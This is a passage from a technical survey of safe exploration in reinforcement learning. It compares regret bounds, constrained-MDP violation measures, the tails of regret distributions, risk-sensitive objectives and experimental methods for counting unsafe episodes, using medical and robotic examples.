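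Plaut and colleagues object that Kosoy's regret bound doesn't show how regret changes over time, and so doesn't imply that the average regret per step tends to zero. This is correct for a fixed discount factor, because losses far beyond the effective horizon hardly affect Kosoy's measure. But as the effective horizon grows, the bound shrinks toward zero as a fraction of the maximum reward. Kosoy's result is therefore a guarantee for agents that plan far ahead, while Plaut and colleagues' result concerns the undiscounted total over a long run. They also object that Bayesian updating is impractical without strong assumptions such as Kosoy's finite list of hypotheses.

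The other paper, *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, lets its agent ask to see what would happen if someone followed a policy it specifies. The number of observed transitions grows only with log T, and what the paper calls "active regret" grows with √T in a large class of environments with traps. Both rates are much better than those of Plaut and colleagues. However, the bound contains a factor that roughly measures how damaging an action can be, and Plaut and colleagues point out that this makes the bound linear in the worst case. The agent also needs a source that can safely try out policies on request, which a mentor who only answers questions can't do.

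### Caution without a mentor

A mentor may be too expensive for every deployed system, or may not arrive in time. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can always choose to do nothing. The agent might be a delivery drone that already flies well in normal weather. Each day it sees the conditions and either stays on the ground, which earns 0, or flies, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

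The reserve used in conservative exploration can't protect this agent. If the reserve grew by 0.1 per round, the agent would have to wait 100,000 rounds before trying an experiment that might lose 10,000, and no reserve is large enough if the loss has no limit.

Liaw and Plaut assume instead that the reward for flying changes gradually with the conditions. It is positive in the most familiar conditions and can fall by at most L for each unit of distance from them. The drone can therefore work out how bad a flight might be before taking off.

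They prove that this caution is necessary. If extreme conditions are common enough that the average distance from familiar conditions is infinite, there is a reward function for which every algorithm that always flies on the first day has infinite expected regret. Many standard bandit algorithms fail this way because they begin by trying every action once.

Caution can't keep regret low if all the conditions are extreme. Suppose L = 1 and the conditions on each of 1,000 days are 1,000 units from the familiar ones. Flying might earn 1 every day, in which case a drone that never flies has a regret of 1,000. Or each flight might earn −999, in which case the first flight alone adds 999 to the drone's regret. The drone can't distinguish these cases without flying, so its expected regret is about 500 or more in at least one of them.

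Between these extremes, an agent can learn safely enough to have sublinear regret. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm defines a trusted region around the familiar conditions, which is larger for longer runs. The agent flies only inside this region, and only where earlier flights haven't shown that flying does harm. Its expected regret is sublinear if each day's conditions come independently from the same distribution. Like the bound for agents with a mentor, this regret bound is weak when it takes many numbers to describe the conditions.

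The model represents an irreparable mistake as a very large loss on one day. In the model, each day's conditions don't depend on what the drone did before, so a crashed drone can fly again the next day. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a trap like the burnt-out pump, where a mistake changes every later state.

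## Does low regret mean few unsafe episodes?

Regret includes the loss from a burnt-out pump because the pump no longer earns any reward. It includes other harm only if that harm also lowers the reward, or if the designer measures it separately. Suppose one of the three blood pressure drugs slowly damages the kidneys but keeps more patients in the target range than the other two. The program's reward counts only good weeks, so a policy that gives everyone this drug is optimal and has zero regret.

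### When the reward leaves out the harm

Learning the reward from data doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the hospital trains a model to predict how many good weeks a course of treatment will produce, and the program uses these predictions as its reward. The model is exactly right on 999 of every 1,000 past records. The remaining record is for a rare drug combination, for which the model predicts 12 good weeks when the correct number is 2. The model's average error over the records is therefore only 0.01 weeks.

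An agent that maximises the predicted value will give this combination to every patient. Its regret is zero when calculated from the model's predictions. If the best policy is really worth 9 weeks, its true regret is 7 weeks per patient, or 3,500 weeks for 500 patients. The model's average error was small only because doctors rarely used the combination, but the agent always uses it. Further experience won't correct the mistake as long as the reward comes from the model and not from the patients' results.

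Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, recommend measuring safety with a cost separate from the reward. They discuss the objection that a badly designed cost could leave an agent just as unsafe as a badly designed reward, and answer that methods for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too. They also conjecture that costs transfer better between tasks, since a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building. This is a reason to keep cost and reward separate, but it doesn't guarantee that the cost is correct.

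Even with the harm measured correctly, low regret limits the number of unsafe episodes only under further conditions.

### A penalty large enough to show up in the regret

If every unsafe episode has a large shortfall, an agent with low regret can have only a few of them. In *Performance and safety of Bayesian model predictive control*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2020) add a penalty to the reward so that unsafe episodes have large shortfalls. Their controller uses a model of the system to plan the rest of the episode, carries out the first action and then plans again. It doesn't know the model's parameters, so before each episode it draws values for them at random, favoring those the data make more plausible. The reference policy is the same controller with the true parameters.

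Suppose the controller cools a machine for 100 steps per episode, and the ordinary reward at each step lies between −1 and 1. We scale the temperature so that the safety limit is 1. To leave a margin of 0.1, we penalize the controller for exceeding 0.9, subtracting 2,500 times the overshoot from its reward. An episode that breaks the real limit overshoots 0.9 by at least 0.1, so its penalty is at least 250. Its ordinary reward can exceed the reference policy's by at most 200, so its shortfall is at least 50. A regret of 500 therefore allows at most ten such episodes.

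In general, let T be the number of steps, c_R the largest size of the ordinary reward, δ₀ the margin and c_δ the smallest shortfall that the designer wants an unsafe episode to have. The penalty weight must be at least

(2T·c_R + c_δ)/δ₀,

and the expected number of unsafe episodes is then at most the regret divided by c_δ, rounded up. This is the usual conversion from regret to a count, with a penalty that makes unsafe episodes expensive. The designer can't shrink the bound at will by raising c_δ, because the regret includes the penalties and so tends to rise with them.

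The theorem assumes that the controller with the true parameters has an expected overshoot of zero, even beyond the tightened limit. Since an overshoot can't be negative, this means the controller never overshoots. Taken literally, that excludes systems with Gaussian disturbances, which occasionally push the system past the limit under any controller. The theorem also bounds Bayesian regret, so the bound may not hold for a particular machine.

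"Unsafe" has a narrow meaning here too. An episode is unsafe if, at some step, the system breaks a limit in expectation over disturbances and starting states. A single gust that carries a drone out of range does not make an episode unsafe in this sense.

For linear systems with suitable rewards and constraints, Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that regret over N episodes is at most of order √N. The number of unsafe episodes can keep growing, but their share tends to zero. Wabersich and Zeilinger give the rate as 1/N, but dividing the √N bound by N gives a slower rate of 1/√N.

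Their simulations show that lower regret can come with more violations early on. In 100 simulated drone searches in strong winds, they compared the controller with one that always uses its average estimate of the parameters and so explores less. The controller that explores more broke the limits more in the first episodes. Later it did better, and its regret levelled off while the other controller's kept growing.

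### A separate limit on harm

Ray and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on a fixed penalty. First, designers usually can't tell in advance which penalty will produce the safety they want. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a penalty that gives a safe final policy may not keep the agent safe while it learns. Wabersich and Zeilinger's formula solves the first problem where their assumptions hold, but the drone's early violations are an example of the second.

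The alternative is a *constrained MDP*, which has one or more costs besides the reward and a limit on each. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) studies a version in which each limit applies to a policy's expected total cost per episode. The reference policy is the best one that respects every limit.

Suppose the hospital counts the weeks in which a patient's blood pressure is dangerously low and allows an average of one per patient. The program can choose between two treatment plans or toss a coin between them:

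| Policy | Good weeks | Dangerous weeks | Constraint violation | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 9 | 2 | +1 | −1.5 |
| Plan B | 6 | 0 | −1 | 1.5 |
| A or B by coin toss | 7.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The coin toss is the best policy within the limit, so shortfall is measured against it. An ordinary MDP has an optimal policy that never randomises, but in a constrained MDP every optimal policy may have to. Plan A's shortfall is negative because it earns more than the coin toss by breaking the limit.

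### Unsafe episodes that cancel out

Now suppose the program alternates between the plans, giving A to one patient and B to the next. The violations are +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on. After 500 patients, the violations and the shortfalls each sum to zero, even though the program used an unsafe policy for 250 of those patients. Efroni and colleagues call this "error cancellations".

A policy's violation is its expected cost minus the limit. The *weak violation regret* is the sum of the violations, including negative ones. The *strong violation regret* is the sum when negative violations are counted as zero, as with shortfalls against a default. If there are several limits, theorists compute the total for each and report the largest. The program's weak violation regret is 0 and its strong violation regret is 250. The shortfalls also have a weak and a strong version, and the strong one here is 375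 good weeks.

Even the strong version applies to policies rather than to individual patients, like the conditions on expected return in conservative exploration. If the program chooses each patient's plan by tossing a coin, no episode has a violation, but about 250 patients still get plan A. Ray and colleagues mention stricter conditions, such as a limit on the probability of a high total cost or a separate limit for every state.

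This kind of alternation is a known weakness of *primal-dual* algorithms, which practitioners prefer. These algorithms put a penalty λ on each unit of cost, raising it after a violation and lowering it after an episode whose cost is below the limit. In the example, plan A is worth 9 − 2λ and plan B is worth 6, so the two are equal at λ = 1.5. Suppose λ starts at 1.4 and changes by 0.2 for each unit that the cost is above or below the limit. An algorithm that always picks the better plan gives A to the first patient, which raises λ to 1.6. It then gives B to the second patient, which lowers λ back to 1.4, and the cycle repeats forever. Smaller steps don't help, because each use of plan A still exceeds the limit by 1.

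Efroni and colleagues proved bounds of order √K on both strong regrets for algorithms that solve the whole constrained planning problem before every episode. For two algorithms that use Lagrange multipliers and need less computation, they bounded only the weak regrets and left open whether such algorithms could also have bounds on the strong ones.

### How many violations remain?

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) gave the first positive answer for an efficient primal-dual algorithm. The algorithm adds a small bonus for randomness in the policy and slightly shrinks the penalty weight on constraint violations after every episode. When the two plans are nearly equal in value, the bonus makes the policy mix them instead of jumping between them, so the oscillations die down. The bonus also pulls the policy slightly away from the optimum, so the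 designer has to make it smaller for longer runs.

With probability at least 1 − δ, both strong regrets are at most of order K^0.93. For a tolerance ε, the number of episodes with a violation of at least ε is then at most of order K^0.93/ε. The share of such episodes therefore tends to zero as K grows, which no bound on weak regret can guarantee.

The rate is extremely slow. With ε set to one dangerous week and all constants to 1, the bound falls below a tenth of all patients only after about 200 trillion patients. A √K bound would reach a tenth after 100. If the hospital wants no violation at all in most episodes, it can give the algorithm a slightly lower limit than the real one, as Müller and colleagues suggest. The share of episodes over the real limit then also tends to zero, but by the same calculation, the bound on that share reaches a tenth only after more than 10²⁸ patients.

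Müller and colleagues consider their theory too pessimistic, and their simulations support this. In a small random problem where reward and safety conflicted, the ordinary primal-dual algorithm kept breaking the safety limit throughout the run, while the new one settled down. The ordinary algorithm had the lower weak regret, so comparing the two by that measure would have favoured the less safe one. However, they chose the settings by trial, because those from the theorem would have needed far more episodes to show a benefit.

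Even if the share of unsafe episodes tends to zero, their number can grow without limit. *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) gives a uniform-PAC guarantee that covers constraint violations as well as shortfalls in reward. Under this guarantee, only finitely many episodes violate the constraints by more than any fixed tolerance.

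Their algorithm also uses Lagrange multipliers and a bonus for random choices, but it shrinks the bonus over time, so it can run indefinitely. Like UBEV's, its confidence intervals don't widen as episodes pass, whereas those of Müller and colleagues depend on the planned length of the run.

The bound on the number of violations grows as 1/ε⁷, so halving the tolerance ε multiplies it by 128. The bound also contains the horizon to the 25th power. For the blood pressure program, with a tolerance of one dangerous week and the safest policy one week below the limit, the bound is about 3 × 10³² patients, even without constants and logarithms.

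In principle, the hospital can use this guarantee by lowering the algorithm's limit by a small fixed amount. Only finitely many episodes can then exceed the real limit, but the return will be slightly lower in all later episodes. Kitamura and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may still break constraints while it explores.

### Starting from a policy that is already safe

Müller and colleagues point out that an agent in an unknown constrained MDP can't avoid all violations without further assumptions, because it can't identify an unsafe action until someone has tried it. Methods that aim for no violations need a safe starting point.

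For small problems, Kitamura and colleagues list two algorithms, OptPress-LP and DOPE, that have no violation in any episode and regret of order √K. Triple-Q's total violation is also zero, but only in the weak sense, so it could still use unsafe policies.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, extend the idea to robots with continuous movements. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious *prior policy* that comes from a simulator or from recorded data. It keeps a running total of the cost in each episode and makes the following check before every action:

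1. It takes the action that its exploring policy proposes.
2. It estimates, pessimistically, the cost of taking this action and then following the prior policy for the rest of the episode.
3. It adds the cost so far. If the sum is below the budget, it carries out the action. Otherwise it does what the prior policy would do.

Suppose a car has a cost budget of 5 and has already incurred 3. Ignoring discounting, it may take an action whose pessimistic cost estimate is 1.5, since the total is 4.5. If the estimate is 2.5, the prior policy takes over. The car can therefore try actions that the prior policy never would, provided that it can hand over control afterwards and the estimated total stays within the budget.

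SOOPER improves its exploring policy in a learned model of the car, where mistakes do no damage. A simulated episode ends as soon as the prior policy would have to take over, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would still have earned. The agent can do better than that estimate only by finding routes that are safe and more rewarding. A bonus for uncertainty leads it to places where new data would improve the model, and a better model makes the pessimistic estimates less strict.

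Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The main assumption is that, from every state, the prior policy incurs no more cost than the best policy within the budget. This includes states the prior policy would never enter by itself. The proof also requires Gaussian disturbances, smooth dynamics with known constants and a model with accurate uncertainty estimates.

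With the same probability, the regret over N episodes is at most of the order of

Γ^(7/2) · √N,

where Γ measures how much the data from N episodes, each with on the order of log N steps, can reveal about the dynamics. Because every policy stays within the budget, none can beat the reference by being unsafe, and the shortfalls can't cancel. Wendl and colleagues describe the bound as sublinear, but this depends on Γ. If Γ grows as fast as N^(1/7), the bound is already linear.

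Some earlier safe methods ignore reward when they first explore, so their guarantees cover only the final policy. SOOPER's regret bound also limits the reward lost during learning.

In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior policy under slightly wrong physics and then let the agent learn under the correct physics. SOOPER stayed within the budget in all five tasks and ended up performing at least as well as every competing method that also stayed within the budget. They then tested it on a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, it stayed within the budget throughout training and ended with about twice the prior policy's reward.

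In further tests, costs stayed high in two tasks when simulated episodes no longer ended at the point of handover, because the agent had no reason to avoid relying on the prior policy. Adding random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions between −1 and 1 did not cause violations, even though the theorem doesn't cover such noise. In a navigation task with a smaller target, a hand-written policy that only brakes also kept the robot safe, but the robot learned more slowly than with a trained prior.

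### Cost over the whole of training

Experimenters also have to decide how to summarise the harm in a training run. Ray and colleagues proposed the *cost rate* when they introduced Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without touching hazards:

cost rate = (all costs during training) / (all time steps during training).

A step has a cost of 1 if it involves an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise. In the experiments, each episode has 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25, so the average training episode is within the limit if the cost rate (the average cost per step) is at most 0.025. The simpler robots train for 10 million steps, so they can have up to 250,000 unsafe steps and still meet the limit on average.

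Ray and colleagues chose a rate over a total so that researchers could compare runs of different lengths. They also count every cost, not just the excess over the limit, because equal costs usually mean equal risk. This makes the cost rate a better record of actual harm than violation regret, which ignores any cost within the limit. But as in the weak version, low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones. A robot whose costs alternate between 0 and 50 has the same cost rate, 0.025, as one with a cost of 25 in every episode. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that a very long run can also hide a bad start in the average.

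Ray and colleagues' results show why a theoretical guarantee isn't enough. Across 18 tasks, they compared three constrained methods with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs. The two methods that adjust a penalty on cost ended with only about 2 to 3% of PPO's excess cost, about a quarter of its cost rate, and 24 to 33% of its return. The third, Constrained Policy Optimization, tries to satisfy the limit at every update. It kept 78% of PPO's return but also 59% of its excess cost, which Ray and colleagues attribute to approximation errors.

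Wendl and colleagues, whose tests include Safety Gym tasks, report the largest cost at any point in training instead of the average. Each figure is an average over 128 episodes with the same policy, so single episodes may have exceeded the limit unnoticed. The largest cost shows that the alternating robot exceeds the limit, but it is 50 both for that robot and for one that reaches 50 once and stays within the limit in the other 9,999 episodes. The alternating robot's strong violation regret is 125,000, and the other robot's is 25.

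## What does average regret say about an unlucky run?

A bound on expected regret limits the average regret over many complete runs of the learning process, but a hospital that installs the blood pressure program gets only one run.

### Variation within a run and between runs

Agents A, B and C had the same regret but spread their shortfalls differently over the episodes of a single run. Regret can also vary between runs of the same algorithm. One patient's good or bad luck doesn't change that patient's shortfall, but it affects which policies the agent uses next, so an unlucky start can lead to a bad policy for every later patient.

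Suppose two algorithms each choose treatments for 1,000 patients, every return lies between 0 and 1, and both algorithms have an expected regret of 10. The first has a regret of 10 in every run. The second has no regret in 99 runs out of 100 and a regret of 1,000 in the other, where every patient gets a return of 0. In 99 out of 100 comparisons between a single run of each, the second algorithm will look better.

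If 100 hospitals each run their own copy of the second algorithm, on average one hospital fails all its patients. If they share one copy, there is a 1% chance that it fails every patient at all 100 hospitals.

### Why the lowest expected regret comes with a heavy tail

Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, study algorithms whose expected regret matches the Lai–Robbins lower bound, which they call "optimized". One example is KL-UCB, a version of UCB that uses the quantity kl to set its confidence intervals. They prove that for many kinds of reward, including normally distributed ones, the regret R(T) of such an algorithm satisfies

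P(R(T) > x) ≈ 1/x

for large x, up to a constant fraction of T. The symbol ≈ compares only logarithms, so it leaves out constants and slower-growing factors. Over a million rounds, the chance of a regret above 10,000 is then on the order of one in 10,000. A distribution whose extreme values become rare this slowly is *heavy-tailed*.

Ordinary runs don't show how large the regret can be in an unlucky one. With two arms, a gap of 0.5 and noise of variance 1, a separate result by Fan and Glynn gives a regret of about 55 after a million rounds, with a standard deviation of about 21. A run that almost always uses the wrong arm has a regret of about 500,000. If that happens once in a million runs, it adds only 0.5 to the expected regret, so minimising the average does little to prevent it. The average squared regret is far more sensitive to such a run, which adds 250,000 to it, while ordinary runs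 add only about 3,500.

The usual cause is a bad start for the best arm. Suppose arm 1 has an average reward of 0.6, arm 2 has 0.5, and the noise is normal with variance 1. If arm 1's early results average some m below 0.5, KL-UCB stops trying it after about

n = 2·log(T)/(0.5 − m)² tries.

The chance that n results average m is about exp(−n(0.6 − m)²/2). Substituting n gives

T^(−((0.6 − m)/(0.5 − m))²).

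For 10,000 rounds, an average of 0.4 would have to last about 1,840 tries, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶. An average of −0.5 would have to last only 18 tries, which has a probability of about one in 70,000. As m falls further, the exponent approaches −1, so a few terrible results are the most likely way to lose the best arm.

The opposite mistake, overrating arm 2, is much less likely to last. The algorithm would keep using arm 2, so its lucky results would have to continue for most of the run. Fan and Glynn prove that in runs with very large regret, the inferior arms' observed averages are still close to the truth.

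The tail is thinner when each treatment either works or fails, because no single result can be worse than a failure. If treatment A cures 70% of patients and B cures 40%, KL-UCB stops choosing A if its first log(T)/0.51 or so results are all failures, which happens with probability about T^(−2.36). With cure rates of 50% and 49%, the exponent is −1.03, but each wrong choice loses only 0.01 cures on average. In Fan and Glynn's simulations with cure rates of 50% and 40% and 5,000 patients, the tail followed the predicted exponent of −1.36.

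*Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends the analysis to algorithms that assume much less about the rewards, for instance only that they lie in a known range. It shows that the property behind the exact 1/x rate fails for this class. An algorithm that allows for more kinds of reward has to try each arm more often before giving up on it, which makes the tail thinner.

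### When the designer misjudges the noise

KL-UCB for normal rewards needs to know their variance. If the designer assumes σ² and the true variance is σ₀², Fan and Glynn prove that, with two arms, the chance of a regret above x falls as

x^(−σ²/σ₀²).

If the true variance is twice the assumed one, the exponent is −1/2. The chance of choosing the wrong arm in most of a million rounds rises from about one in a million to about one in a thousand, and the expected number of wrong choices grows roughly as √T instead of log T. At four times the assumed variance, that number grows at least roughly as fast as T^(3/4). Fan and Glynn simulated arms with average rewards of 0.1 and 0 and measured how often the algorithm used the worse arm in at least 80% of rounds. For true variances from 1 to 4, the exponents settled close to the predicted values.

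Correlated results are similarly harmful even if the variance is right. Suppose the best arm succeeds 80% of the time and the runner-up 70%. With independent results, the exponent is −1.34. But if the best arm succeeds 87.5% of the time after a success and 50% after a failure, it still succeeds 80% of the time overall, but its failures come in streaks and the exponent is −0.58.

Fan and Glynn's remedy is to multiply the logarithm in KL-UCB's confidence interval by 1 + b. This multiplies the expected regret by about the same factor and changes the tail exponent from −1 to −(1 + b). With b = 1, the expected regret roughly doubles, and the chance of losing most of a million-round run falls from about one in a million to about one in a trillion. The algorithm can also handle a variance up to 1 + b times the assumed one. No algorithm with lower expected regret can guarantee this exponent on every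 problem.

### What happens in the remaining δ of runs

A high-probability bound is more informative about a single run than an average is. Dann and colleagues describe expected regret as the mean of a distribution and high-probability regret as a quantile. A quantile shows how often the regret exceeds a limit but not by how much.

Suppose a program compares two drugs and permanently drops one when the results seem clear. In 99% of runs, it drops the worse drug, and its regret stops growing at 200. In the other 1%, it drops the better drug almost immediately and loses 0.1 cures per patient from then on.

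| Patients | Regret in 99% of runs | Regret in 1% of runs | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 208 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 100,000 | 1,198 |
| 100,000,000 | 200 | 10,000,000 | 100,198 |

In every row, regret is at most 200 with probability 0.99, but expected regret eventually grows by one lost cure per thousand patients.

For a run of known length T, setting δ to 1/T keeps the expected regret low, but the chance of a disastrous run still shrinks only as 1/T, as it does for the optimized algorithms. Making δ much smaller widens the usual confidence intervals and raises the worst-case regret. With δ = e^(−√T), the worst-case regret grows as T^(3/4) instead of √T. Over a million rounds, that is about 32,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

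### Designs with a thinner tail

Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, found a way to guard against unlucky runs with less added regret. An algorithm has a *light* tail if its chance of linear regret shrinks at least as fast as e^(−T^β) for some β > 0. They first prove that no algorithm that is consistent in the Lai–Robbins sense can have a light tail. Getting one therefore means accepting faster-growing regret on easy problems, but the worst-case rate can stay almost the same.

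Their change is to the bonus that the algorithm adds for uncertainty after n tries:

- the usual bonus is σ·√(η·log(T)/n),
- the new bonus is σ·√(η·T·log(T))/n,

where η is a tuning constant. The new bonus is √(T/n) times as large. With T = 10,000 and σ = η = 1, it is 3.0 instead of 0.30 after 100 tries, and 0.30 instead of 0.10 after 1,000. The algorithm therefore explores much more at the start, but its bonus then shrinks faster.

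The algorithm would discard the best arm after few tries only if the arm's results were bad enough to overcome a very large bonus. After many tries the bonus is small, but the arm's average is unlikely to be far enough from its true mean to cause the mistake. Combining the two probabilities bounds the chance of linear regret by the order of e^(−c√T) for some constant c. Simchi-Levi and colleagues prove that no algorithm with the best worst-case rate can improve on the √T in the exponent. The expected regret is at most of the order of √(T·log T) on every problem. Both rates still hold if the designer underestimates the noise.

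The new bonus can add considerable regret when one arm is clearly better. With a gap of 0.5 and the same T, σ and η, a rule that drops an arm once the confidence intervals separate needs to try the worse arm about 147 times with the usual bonus and 1,214 times with the new one, so the regret rises from about 74 to 607.

In short runs, careful tuning can remove this drawback. Simchi-Levi and colleagues ran each algorithm 5,000 times for 500 rounds on two arms with average rewards of 0.2 and 0.8. At the best of four settings, UCB earned an average of 390 with the usual bonus and 393 with the new one, out of a possible 400. At its least cautious setting, the usual UCB averaged 350, and a substantial share of its runs earned only about 100, roughly what the worse arm would earn if used in every round. The new version had almost no such runs. It also needs tuning, however, since with four arms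 its average ranged from 371 at the best setting to 310 at the worst.

Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023) show in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* that a designer can make linear regret less likely by allowing more average regret on each fixed problem. If the average regret allowed over T rounds is of order T^β, the chance of linear regret can shrink about as fast as e^(−T^β), and β can be as high as 1/2 without harming the worst-case rate. Knowing T also helps, because the algorithm can then match its early exploration to the length of the run. With β = 1/4 and a million rounds, the lowest achievable chance of a regret above 10,000 on a fixed problem is about e^(−32) if the algorithm knows T and about e^(−10) if it doesn't, ignoring constants and logarithms.

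*Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Khodadadian and Moharrami, 2025) gives the first bounds on the whole tail of the regret distribution for tasks with several steps. It replaces the logarithm in UCB-VI's bonus with a term proportional to K^α, where the designer picks α between 0 and 1. A larger α makes very large regret less likely, but the bound on expected regret also grows as K^α. The constants are so large that, if the smallest gap between actions is 0.1 good weeks, the bound is uninformative for the blood pressure program until the hospital has treated at least 19 million patients.

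### Objectives that give bad outcomes more weight

A thin tail in the distribution of regret means very bad runs are rare, but even a program that has learned the optimal policy may expose some patients to severe harm. The drug that kills one patient in a hundred and cures the rest has the same expected return as the one that cures everyone but causes headaches that lower each return by 0.01. A *risk-sensitive* objective can assign the two drugs different values.

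*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average over the worst share τ of outcomes. With τ = 0.05, the worst five patients in a hundred on the first drug are one who dies and four who are cured, so its CVaR is 0.8. The second drug's CVaR is 0.99. For a return X between 0 and 1, an equivalent formula is

CVaR = max over b of {b − E[max(b − X, 0)]/τ},

where b acts as a threshold for a bad outcome. The shortfall of an episode is now the best achievable CVaR minus that of the policy the agent used, and regret is again the sum.

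Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, proves that a version of UCB-VI has CVaR regret of order

√(SAK/τ)

for long runs, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the known lower bound. To reach this rate, earlier work had to assume that returns vary continuously. That excludes the blood pressure program, whose returns are whole numbers of good weeks.

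The regret is 1/√τ times as large as for the ordinary average. With τ = 0.05 this factor is about 4.5, so the program needs 20 times as many patients to reach the same average shortfall. The factor arises because the agent must estimate how far returns fall below the threshold b and then divide by τ. Chen shows that this amount has a variance of at most about τ, so its standard deviation is at most about √τ, and dividing by τ leaves 1/√τ. This rate is the largest term in the bound only in very long runs. For the blood pressure program, other terms are larger until about 7.5 billion patients, ignoring logarithms. The guarantee also holds only with probability 1 − δ, so it doesn't rule out a run in which the learning itself goes wrong.

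*Entropic risk* gives bad outcomes exponentially more weight:

ρ(X) = −(1/β)·log E[e^(−βX)].

A larger positive β means more caution, and as β approaches zero, ρ becomes the ordinary average. With β = 5, the fatal drug scores 0.82 and the other 0.99.

Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, apply this measure at every step of a discounted task. They count the simulated samples an algorithm needs to identify a policy within ε of optimal. Leaving out logarithms, the known lower bound is of the order of

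SA·e^(|β|/(1−γ)) / (ε²β²),

and they prove an upper bound with the same exponential factor, where the best earlier one had its square.

For the heating program with ten temperature bands, three settings, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the ordinary objective requires about 30,000 samples. With β = 1, the lower bound is about 660,000 and the upper bound about 660 million, again ignoring constants. The exponential factor arises because very unlikely outcomes can affect the choice of policy. The value lies between 0 and 10, so at β = 1 the worst outcome has e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times the weight of the best, and an event with a chance of one in 22,000 can matter. Doubling the effective horizon to 20 steps raises the lower bound to about 15 billion samples.

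## How are regret and bad episodes measured in experiments, and what have the tests found?

Regret and bad-episode counts both depend on shortfalls. An agent can't observe these, but an experimenter often can, because whoever builds a test task knows its transition probabilities and rewards.

### Exact shortfalls in small tasks

In a small MDP with known probabilities, the experimenter can calculate every shortfall exactly:

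1. Work backwards from the last step to find the optimal value of each state.
2. Before each episode, copy the policy that the agent is about to use. Work backwards again, this time always taking the actions that this policy would take.
3. Subtract the policy's value in the starting state from the optimal value. The result is Δ_k.
4. Add up the shortfalls to get the regret, and count those above ε to get the bad-episode count.

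This takes very little computing. A simulated version of the blood pressure program has 360 combinations of state, drug and week, and each requires an average over ten possible next states, so step 1 needs about 3,600 multiplications. Step 2 needs about 1,200 per patient.

### Estimating shortfalls by repeated runs

A robot simulator doesn't provide a list of transition probabilities, so the experimenter has to choose a reference policy, such as the best controller anyone has trained, and estimate values by experiment. To estimate the value of the agent's policy at some episode, the experimenter freezes the policy and runs it many times from the same starting state, without letting the agent learn from these runs.

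If the returns have standard deviation σ, the number of runs needed for a 95% margin of error m is about

n = (1.96·σ/m)².

Estimating a policy's value to within a margin of 0.05 takes about 384 runs when σ = 0.5, the largest possible standard deviation for returns between 0 and 1. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. If the reference policy's value is also unknown, estimating the difference between the two policies' values to within 0.05 takes about 768 runs of each policy.

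Doing this for each of 1,000 training episodes would take at least 384,000 extra runs. An experimenter can avoid most of these runs by testing the policy only once every 50 episodes, for example, but could then miss a bad policy that the agent used between tests.

Total regret is easier to estimate than the number of bad episodes. In each episode, the reference policy's value minus the agent's return is a very noisy estimate of the shortfall, but it is right on average. Over 1,000 episodes, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of at most 0.5 × √1,000, or about 16. Averaging over 100 complete training runs reduces this to about 1.6. The experimenter can therefore estimate expected regret from ordinary training records if the reference value is accurate, but can't estimate a bad-episode count this way.

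### Bad luck is not a bad policy

Counting the episodes in which the agent's return was lower than the reference policy's can overstate the number of bad episodes, because returns vary by chance. Suppose the agent and the reference use the same policy, which succeeds 90% of the time. If they run independently, the agent fails while the reference succeeds in 9% of episodes (0.1 × 0.9). Over 1,000 episodes, this method would report about 90 bad ones, although the agent's expected return always equals the reference's.

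The method can also report too few bad episodes. If the agent's policy succeeds 85% of the time, its shortfall is 0.05 in every episode. With a tolerance of 0.01, all 1,000 episodes are bad, but the method counts only the 135 or so in which the agent does worse than the reference. The method never uses the tolerance, so no choice of tolerance would make it correct.

Running each policy many times reduces the number of miscounted episodes but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose the true shortfall is always 0.08 and the tolerance is 0.1, so no episode is bad. With 384 runs per policy, random error would still push about a fifth of the estimates above 0.1. The experimenter can choose a tolerance far from the common shortfalls, or report how many episodes have shortfalls clearly above the tolerance, clearly below it, or too close to classify.

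The tolerance should correspond to a meaningful amount in the task, such as half a good week for a patient. The experimenter should fix it before seeing the results, because it is otherwise easy to pick one that favours a particular agent. Plotting the number of bad episodes at every tolerance avoids having to choose one.

### How many runs, and how long?

Even exact shortfalls vary from one training run to the next, so researchers repeat the whole training run with different *seeds*, the numbers that start a computer's random number generator. Testing one trained policy a thousand times doesn't measure this variation, because all the tests share the same training history.

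*Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) reports that an agent with no good way of exploring solved an exploration task with one seed because its random starting data happened to contain a successful attempt. Testing only a few seeds can also miss rare failures, which matters for algorithms whose regret has a heavy tail. If 20 runs all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

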